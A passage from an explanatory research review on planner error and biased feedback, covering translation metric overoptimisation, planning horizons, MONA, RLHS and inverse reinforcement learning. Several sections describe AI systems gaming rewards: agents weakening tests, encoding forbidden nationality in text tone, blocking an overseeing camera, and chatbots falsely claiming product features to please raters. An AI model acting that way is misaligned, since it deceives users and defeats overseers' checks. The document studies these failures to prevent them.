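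Human annotators then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair they were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored them significantly better. In one Chinese sentence, a seller said that an item had not shipped yet. Choosing by either MetricX or XCOMET, a relative of COMET, gave a fluent translation in which the item was out of stock.

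Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen in this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency, and that because newer models are already fluent, only the loss of accuracy remains. They considered scarce training data as a cause, but the results were not clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as social media posts. They also point to the design of MetricX, which compares a candidate with the samples without using the source text, so an invented detail that appears in many samples raises a candidate's score. But quality estimation metrics use the source and did no better overall, so this is at most part of the explanation.

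An ensemble of metrics worked better. It chose the sample with the best average rank across several metrics, and annotators found its choices significantly better than greedy decoding's. As with a pool of annotators, averaging cancels only the errors that differ. The neural metrics agreed with each other when they disagreed with the annotators, which suggests that they share some errors. The best ensemble also included word-overlap measures, which aren't trained on ratings and so can't pick up raters' biases.

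### Systems tuned to metrics, judged by people

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) repeated this comparison on whole systems in 2025. Its organisers ranked the systems with automatic metrics, then had people judge the leading ones. They had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations.

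One entrant, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had been trained by reinforcement learning on scores from XCOMET and from GEMBA, a method that prompts a language model to grade translations. The automatic ranking used metrics closely related to both. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that this ranking put the system first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. The human judges never put it alone in first place, and it was statistically tied with the best system in only two pairs, English into Italian and English into Korean. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall. Human scores run from 0 to 100.

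| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 |

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain the discrepancy, but they couldn't test this because they had no version of the system trained without metrics as rewards. The training did not ruin the system, which was the best small open model in ten language pairs. The collapse in Egyptian Arabic probably has a more specific cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, which speakers of the dialect noticed at once. Quality estimation metrics would probably miss this error because of a design flaw, which is that they usually take no label for the target language.

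Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that the organisers would stop using automatic metrics to pre-select systems and would have people judge every system. Pre-selection had meant that a system the metrics underrated might never reach a human judge.

Developers have started to replace the older metrics with language models. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, drops XCOMET and MetricX, which it says no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) have language models compare candidate translations in pairs, which did clearly better on the 2025 test data than scoring each candidate separately. But in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie (2025) reports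 that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems, while older metrics that used reference translations were better at judging individual passages. A planner that selects among candidates depends on judgments of individual passages.

### When the raters are at fault

A limited search can hide a bias that raters share, just as narrow beams hid the empty translation, but a shared bias is harder to discover. People found the faults of COMET, MetricX and XCOMET because they could see errors such as a wrong year or an invented stock shortage when they looked.

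Some of the human scores in the 2025 evaluation were also doubtful. The task was to translate English into Serbian in Cyrillic script, but a few systems used the Latin alphabet, which Serbian speakers also read easily. Some annotators marked every word of these translations as an error without looking for actual mistakes, and gave them scores from 10 to 90. One of these systems, UvA-MT, scored 76.2 overall, against 90.0 for Claude 4. When a translation researcher re-annotated 40 of the documents, the two systems scored about the same.

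Some penalty for the wrong script was fair, and one researcher's second opinion is not conclusive. But a metric trained on the original scores could learn to weight the alphabet more heavily than the meaning. A system optimised for that metric would score well with the same annotators, no matter how thorough its search was.

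## Short planning horizons and truncated rollouts

An agent that repairs software or advises shoppers collects rewards over many steps, whereas a translation gets a single score once it is complete. The agent's planner determines how much the later rewards count. A planner with a short horizon misses behaviour whose reward comes late, which is a form of planner error. This error can hide a bias in the feedback or make it worse, depending mostly on when the overrated reward arrives.

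### Discounting and the effective horizon

Developers usually set the planning horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so the planner maximises

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. A planner can instead use a hard cutoff, called a truncated rollout, where it simulates a fixed number of steps and ignores everything after them.

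Suppose an agent can choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 now and another that gives a reward of 3 after 20 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth $3 \times 0.9^{20} = 0.36$ now, so the agent takes the immediate one. With γ at 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 2.45, so the agent waits.

One of the two rewards may be a mistake by the raters. If the delayed 3 is the mistake, the short horizon hides the bias. For example, a coding assistant might weaken a test suite now and collect undeserved praise for a clean report 20 steps later, but with a short horizon it never finds this plan worthwhile. If the immediate 1 is the mistake, the short horizon amplifies the bias relative to an exact planner that uses the true discount factor. Raters may like a quick patch that will soon break, while the delayed 3 is a deserved reward for a sound repair. The planner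 with the short horizon then picks the patch, and the planner with the long horizon picks the repair.

The horizon makes no difference if the bias acts within a single step and that step doesn't affect later ones. Suppose raters overrate agreement by 1.5 points in every turn of a conversation, as in the sky example, and no turn affects the next. An exact planner then agrees with the user every time at any discount factor.

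### Matching the horizon to the data

A short horizon can also help for a reason unrelated to raters. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors. The evaluation discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is part of the problem and defines good performance. The planning discount $\gamma$ is a setting that the developer can lower. The planner uses a learned model of the environment, which estimates the effects of each action in each state from $n$ samples.

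The loss is the largest shortfall, over all starting states, between the best policy and the one the planner finds. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and the planner knows them exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) R_{\max} + \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|/\delta\big)}{n}}.$$

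Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are optimal at discount γ in at least one environment with the same rewards.

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards. With a true discount of 0.99, a planning discount γ of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, this loss is 100 − 10 = 90. The second term is the error from estimating the model with limited samples. It grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, because a longer plan uses the model more often and each mistake affects more future reward. The squared horizon is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. More data shrinks this term, so the best planning discount rises as data accumulates.

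Discounting acts as regularisation, a restriction that stops a learner from fitting errors in its data, because it limits how many policies can be optimal. With γ at 0 and no ties, only the policy that always takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that can be optimal, and with γ close enough to 1 the set includes at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A shorter horizon therefore restricts the planner to a smaller class of policies, as in the theorem of Arumugam and colleagues.

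Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems of this size, with a true discount of 0.99. The loss followed a U-shaped curve as γ rose. Even with 50 recorded runs of ten steps each, the best planning discount averaged no more than about 0.65. Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U shape. They also calculated that the bound favours the full horizon in such problems only with more than about 900,000 samples for each action in each state. With the small amount of data used in the experiments, it would favour no lookahead. The bound therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but is a poor guide to the best planning discount.

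The same pattern appears with other restrictions. In a simulated lunar landing task, Arumugam and colleagues learned a model of the environment and then trained policies inside it, using neural networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Larger networks did better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the real task. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the depth of a tree search that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of runs. An intermediate depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of runs grew from 5,000 to 100,000. In this case, a shorter horizon reduced the planner's own sampling error.

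None of these experiments involved biased rewards. To choose the horizon in practice, Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, in which the developer plans with one part of the data and estimates the resulting policy's value with another. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed discount at every data size. But if raters share a bias, both parts of the data contain it, so cross-validation would adjust the horizon for noise but not for bias.

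### A bias that more data does not shrink

Jiang and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for rewards estimated from samples, but there too the error shrinks as data accumulates, unlike feedback bias. Their proof is easy to adapt to biased feedback because it mainly requires a limit on the error in the planner's estimate of any policy's value.

Suppose the planner knows the environment perfectly, but the proxy reward can be wrong by up to $b$ at every step. The discounted total for any policy is then wrong by at most

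$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The planner may overrate the policy it chooses by this much and underrate the best policy by as much again. The loss is therefore at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) R_{\max} + \frac{2b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a true discount of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this gives the following limits on the loss.

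| Reward bias per step (b) | Planning discount 0.9 (90 + 20b) | Planning discount 0.99 (200b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 102 | 120 |

The short horizon has the lower limit only if 90 + 20b is less than 200b, which requires $b$ to exceed 0.5. The threshold doesn't depend on the two discount factors. Writing $H$ for the true effective horizon and $h$ for the planner's, the bound is

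$$H R_{\max} - h\,(R_{\max} - 2b),$$

which is a straight line in $h$. If $b$ is below half of $R_{\max}$, the bound always favours the longest horizon, and if $b$ is above half, it favours looking no further than the immediate reward. A reward bias alone therefore never produces a U shape in this bound.

The case for a short horizon is weaker still, because the bound favours the shorter horizon only when $b$ exceeds 0.5, and it is then above 100 at every horizon. A policy can't lose more than 100 points here, so the bound guarantees nothing in those cases. Errors larger than 0.5 can reverse even the biggest possible difference between two rewards.

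Bias does shorten the best horizon when the model also contains sampling error. If the second term of the original bound is roughly $c h^2$, where $c$ shrinks as data accumulates, the combined bound is lowest at

$$h = \frac{R_{\max} - 2b}{2c}.$$

With $c$ at 0.01, the best effective horizon is 50 steps without bias and 30 steps with a bias of 0.2. More data lengthens both, up to the full horizon, even when the bias stays the same.

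The analysis so far assumes the worst case, in which a short-sighted planner loses everything beyond its horizon and the raters err by the full amount at every step. In many tasks the losses are smaller. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of the rewards and the environment that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. For example, looking further ahead brings little benefit if actions have only brief effects.

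Short horizons may also reduce the harm from a wrong reward. Karwowski and colleagues found a smaller drop in true reward for short-sighted agents. But their proxy rewards were random, so the finding may not hold for raters' biases, which could fall mostly on early rewards or mostly on late ones.

### Planning with a learned world and a learned reward

An agent that can't safely experiment in the real world often learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the reward is also learned, the planner uses the world model to predict which states a plan will reach and the reward model to score them. A plan can then score highly because the reward model overrates a state, or because the world model wrongly predicts that the plan will reach a good one.

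Picking the highest-scoring plan favours plans whose scores are inflated by errors in both the world model and the reward model. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and each score contains an independent error from each model, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winning plan's score is on average about 4.6 points too high, with half of the excess coming from each model. With the reward model's error alone, the excess would average 3.2 points.

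The two errors are likely to occur together. A world model is least reliable in states unlike those it learned from, and raters have probably labelled few of those states. A planner that searches widely will therefore tend to find imagined situations for which both the world model and the reward model had little training data. It can score a plan without trying it, so raters may have no chance to correct the score before the agent acts. New labels are more useful when behaviour changes gradually and raters see early examples of what is going wrong.

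*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this tendency by having the planner look for exploitable plans before deployment. Its method, ReQueST, first learns a world model from random behaviour. It then generates imagined sequences of states for the user to label as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrains the reward model on the labels. It generates some sequences to maximise predicted reward, which exposes states that the reward model overrates. It generates others to minimise predicted reward, to be as unfamiliar as possible, or to cause the most disagreement among several copies of the reward model. The deployed agent simulates a fixed number of steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

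In one experiment with ReQueST, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square while avoiding a trap in the opposite corner. It trained near the goal but started near the trap when tested. Two comparison methods collected labels only on behaviour that occurred during training, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

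The users were simulated and labelled every state correctly, so the only problem was that labels were missing where they were needed. If real raters shared a bias, their new labels would only reinforce the mistake. Imagined plans can also be hard to judge. ReQueST has a setting for how realistic they must be, and the best value differed between tasks. The trap problem needed unrealistic examples, while a car racing game worked best with examples that were possible under the world model.

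### Short rollouts from real states

Another remedy is to use the world model for only a few steps at a time. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used method of this kind, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). It picks a state that the agent has actually visited, simulates $k$ steps from there under the current policy, and adds the simulated steps to the training data. Because each rollout starts from a real state, errors build up over only $k$ steps, even if the task lasts for thousands.

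Janner and colleagues bound how much worse a policy can do in reality than these rollouts predict. Their Theorem 4.3 simplifies to

$$\frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\, \epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\, \epsilon_m\right],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has changed since it collected the real data, and $\epsilon_m$ is the world model's one-step error under the new policy. Longer rollouts rely less on outdated data, which lowers the first term, but accumulate more model error, which raises the second.

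The first simulated step lowers the bound exactly when $\epsilon_m$ is smaller than $\epsilon_\pi$. If γ is 0.99 and $\epsilon_\pi$ is 0.1, the bound is lowest at a rollout length of 11 steps when $\epsilon_m$ is 0.09 and 69 steps when it is 0.05.

Under a more cautious version of the theorem, which assumes that a change in policy adds $2\epsilon_\pi$ to the model's error, using the model is never better. In the units of the square bracket, the first simulated step then adds $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$ to the bound and removes only $\epsilon_\pi$. When Janner and colleagues measured real models, the error grew more slowly than this as the policy changed, especially for models trained on more data. The argument for short rollouts therefore depends on both the theorem and how well models generalise in practice.

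Later work kept the basic idea. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there are often 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one once the model is good enough, but real steps remain essential for checking the model's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

Short rollouts make it harder to exploit both models at once, because the planner stays close to states that the agent has visited and that raters may have labelled. But they don't shorten the planning horizon, because an MBPO agent also learns to estimate the long-run reward that follows each state. A reward that arrives long after the rollout ends can therefore still affect its choices. In the earlier coding example, an MBPO agent with a discount of 0.99 could learn to weaken the tests to earn praise later.

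Estimates of model error don't reveal rater bias. Janner and colleagues use a model that predicts rewards as well as states, and they suggest measuring its error on held-out data. If the rewards came from raters who share a bias, this check would not detect it, and the developer could wrongly conclude that long rollouts were safe.

### Myopic training with an overseer's approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shortens the horizon on purpose to prevent harmful plans that an overseer can't recognise. It distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces the second kind because it gives early actions credit for later rewards.

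MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. This judgement must be a forecast and must not depend on what actually happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps the overseer expects to help. In the coding example, the assistant gets no credit for the praise that follows 20 steps later, so it has a reason to weaken the tests only if the overseer approves of weakening them.

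Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. They designed the faults in the rewards, so the experiments contain no bias from human raters.

In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. This earned a high measured reward and a low score on a separate set of good tests. MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the good tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.)

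The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The agent first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. It described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with the same finances. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality label. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as an honest agent could, and changing the label made no difference.

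The third task shows the effect of the horizon most clearly. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw this happen. An agent that used one block to obstruct the camera could push in both blocks and score twice. Planners with short horizons did the task as intended, while those with longer horizons blocked the camera. With noise added to the approval, planners with the shortest horizons could not complete the task at all, and somewhat longer horizons gave the best results. A faulty reward can thus produce the U-shaped pattern that the worst-case bound lacks, if the overrated payoff takes more steps to reach than the good one.

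The pattern isn't guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which a planner that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A myopic agent might also make the first move of a bad plan by accident and then be close enough to finish it. In their fourth experiment, agents bid in a series of auctions, but ordinary training didn't produce the expected collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

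### What myopic training costs

MONA's agents will generally earn less measured reward than fully optimised ones. They may also lose true reward, depending on how good the overseer's approval is. If the overseer could predict the value of each action under the best possible plan, MONA would find an optimal policy. If the approval instead reflects how an expert would continue, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's.

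The loss comes from missing good plans that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later considered it brilliant, so an agent trained on their forecasts would probably never have learned it. For this reason, and because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

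MONA also does not correct single-step biases such as sycophancy. If the overseer likes agreement, agreeing earns a high score immediately, so limiting the horizon cannot remove the incentive to agree. Biased forecasts add another error, because the agent will learn to do whatever looks promising to the overseer. MONA relies on overseers to predict good outcomes rather than detect bad ones, which is an improvement only if they predict well.

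### When raters judge too early

People can sometimes judge an action much better after seeing its results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that give advice, where a user's satisfaction at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next. An assistant can raise that satisfaction by making the user too optimistic. This is the opposite of MONA's case, because the overrated reward comes first and the correction comes later.

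In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

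Liang and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. With hindsight feedback, a language model first simulated the customer's decision and its outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, and the rater then judged the whole experience. A language model also played the customer and the rater, so the training feedback was simulated.

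The chatbot was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained with either PPO or DPO. DPO adjusts a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ratings in the table run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

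The chatbots trained on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that no available television had 8K resolution.

Under immediate feedback, PPO reduced true utility more than DPO did, even though the two earned almost the same rating. PPO generates new answers during training and scores them with a reward model, so it can search further for answers that please the rater. This is consistent with a stronger planner exploiting a bias more fully, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate planner strength. With hindsight feedback, they reached the same true utility.

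Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Both chatbots were newer Llama 3 models trained with DPO, one on each kind of feedback. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Trained on | Rating at once | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Purchases regretted |
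|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, even though one chatbot served them much worse. This is direct evidence of bias in human judgements, but the training did not use these judgements. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

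A longer planning horizon would not have fixed the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, because its reward contained only the first impression and no later penalties for a planner to consider. The rater's horizon had to change first, so that the reward also included later complaints and returned products. The planner's horizon would then have mattered, as in the example of the quick patch and the sound repair.

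Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight limits the error in comparing two policies, and that this limit shrinks quickly as raters see more of the outcome. If rewards vary by at most 1 per step, the error after seeing $N$ steps of the aftermath is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the limit is 9 points with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps and 0.05 with 50. The result assumes that raters correctly value the outcomes they see.

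The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, the version trained with PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger simulator was used. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's estimates of the products don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misrepresenting the products. This makes the simulator's errors harder to exploit than a rater's mistaken expectations.

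Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking. In a variant of the loan task, they based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the decision-maker acted on the agent's summary. The agent soon went back to encoding nationality in the summary's tone, because this led the copy to make more profitable decisions. A shopping assistant trained with hindsight might likewise learn to steer simulated customers towards purchases whose faults appear only after the simulation ends.

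They therefore prefer to rely on forecasts and to deal with single-step bias in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools. That seems reasonable when an early action can corrupt a later evaluation, as in the loan task. In the shop, however, the later evaluation was more trustworthy. If the chatbot had been trained myopically on customers' first impressions, making false claims would still have been the best way to earn reward.

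## Approximate planners used to infer what people want

Some methods learn a reward from what a person does, so they need a planner before they have a reward to act on. The planner represents an assumption about how the person turns wants into actions. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward will contain the error.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains recorded behaviour, such as a person's driving. The program proposes a reward, runs it through an assumed planner and compares the resulting behaviour with what the person (the demonstrator) did. It then adjusts the reward until the two match as closely as possible.

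One common assumption is that the demonstrator plans perfectly. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after the action and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better one. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than the standard models.

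In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after 20 steps, suppose the person values the delayed reward at 3 but plans with a discount factor of 0.9, so that it counts for only 0.36. With β at 1, the person takes the immediate reward 65% of the time. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 can reproduce that 65% only by setting the delayed reward to 0.45. More demonstrations make this estimate more precise but don't move it towards 3. An exact planner that uses the inferred reward will always take the immediate option, because the person's planning error is now a bias in the reward, which better planning can't remove.

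The error can also be in the program's own planner. If the person plans with a discount factor of 0.99 but the program assumes 0.9, the program infers that the delayed reward is worth about 20.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better reward estimates. They explain, as Jiang and colleagues did for ordinary planning, that a shorter horizon limits overfitting when data are scarce. They suggest learning the horizon together with the reward, but observing a single kind of choice isn't enough to determine both. In the example, a value of 3 with a discount factor of 0.9 predicts the same behaviour as a value of 0.45 with a discount factor of 0.99.

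### Why behaviour alone does not determine the reward

Choices with other delays would distinguish those two explanations, because the example allows only one kind of planner error. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a program that allows any planner. They give it the person's complete policy, so observing more choices would add no information.

Part of their Theorem 1 is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Every reward function is therefore compatible with everything the person does. They also take a result from earlier work that, whatever policy the program then follows, its regret under some compatible reward is at least half the worst possible.

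Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude a planner that ignores its reward. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to compute the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, which is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. One such pair combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines the greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

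Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If planner $p$ and reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that flips the sign of its reward and then applies $p$. In the sky example, someone who corrects the user might value accuracy and pursue it well, or might value agreement and pursue it as badly as possible. A program that acted on the second explanation would agree with every mistake the user made.

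Armstrong and Mindermann assume a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign are short. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture holds. They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which it can't get from observation alone.

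### Learning the planner along with the reward

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether fairly weak assumptions are enough to learn a demonstrator's biases. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They then added either the assumption that the program knows the true reward in some tasks or the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

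The tasks were random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. The researchers simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards and no human data were involved. Five demonstrators had a bias:

- The naive one overvalued immediate rewards and didn't foresee giving in to a small reward on the way to a large one.
- The sophisticated one had the same weakness but planned a detour around the temptation.
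- The myopic one looked only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction.
- The underconfident one overestimated that chance.

An optimal demonstrator made six. A noisy version of each, which chose actions by the Boltzmann rule, brought the total to 12.

The researchers used a value iteration network to learn how a demonstrator plans. Value iteration is an exact method that repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. The network imitates these updates with adjustable weights, so a program can fit both the planner and the reward by gradient descent. It made only ten updates, although opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart, so part of its planning error came from its short horizon. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that ten updates were probably too few for the network to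 represent exact value iteration.

Algorithm 1 used 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to train the network, then froze it and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. Algorithm 2, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. For comparison, other networks were trained only on optimal or only on Boltzmann-rational behaviour and weren't adapted to the demonstrator. Another comparison replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed a nearly optimal demonstrator.

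Each inferred reward's score is the true reward earned by planning optimally with it, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published results over demonstrators with and without noise.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, assumes near-optimality | 98.1 | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Network, assumes optimality | 87.3 | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
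| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 73.9 | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, where exact planning recovered 98.1% of the possible reward and the learned planners about 86 to 87%. (The text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but in the full results that figure belongs to a variant that trains the planner and the reward in turns. The version described here scored 88.5%.)

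The full results support this conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat Algorithm 1 on all six of those, even though five had biases that the planner didn't account for. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner did worse than Algorithm 1 in five of the six cases. When the demonstrator was noisy but otherwise unbiased, the exact planner recovered 8.7% of the possible reward, compared with 91.4% for Algorithm 1.

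The wrong assumption caused this collapse, because the network that assumed optimality did equally badly, at 8.5%. A planner that treats mistakes as unlikely probably has to interpret stray moves as deliberate. When optimality was assumed, replacing the network with an exact planner gained about 9 points without noise and less than 1 point with noise. Learning the planner from known rewards gained about 45 points with noise.

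The researchers didn't test an exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise. Shah told Filan that an exact Boltzmann model would do better than the network trained to imitate one. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong assumption about the demonstrator can do far more harm than approximate planning does, but not that learned planners are better than exact ones.

The grids were also a mild test of bias. Shah explained in the interview that the score depended mainly on identifying the square with the highest reward, and a biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals where it is. Among the noiseless demonstrators, the exact planner did worst with the myopic one, at 87.5%, probably because that demonstrator often settled for a nearer reward.

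The impossibility result also showed up in practice. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, Algorithm 2 recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward, yet it predicted behaviour better. On grids with the walls rearranged, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version with that training and 25.7% for the exact planner, which had recovered nearly all the reward. (High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good.) A developer who chose among these methods by how well they predicted people would have picked the one that recovered almost none of the reward.

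### How accurate the model of the person must be

No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

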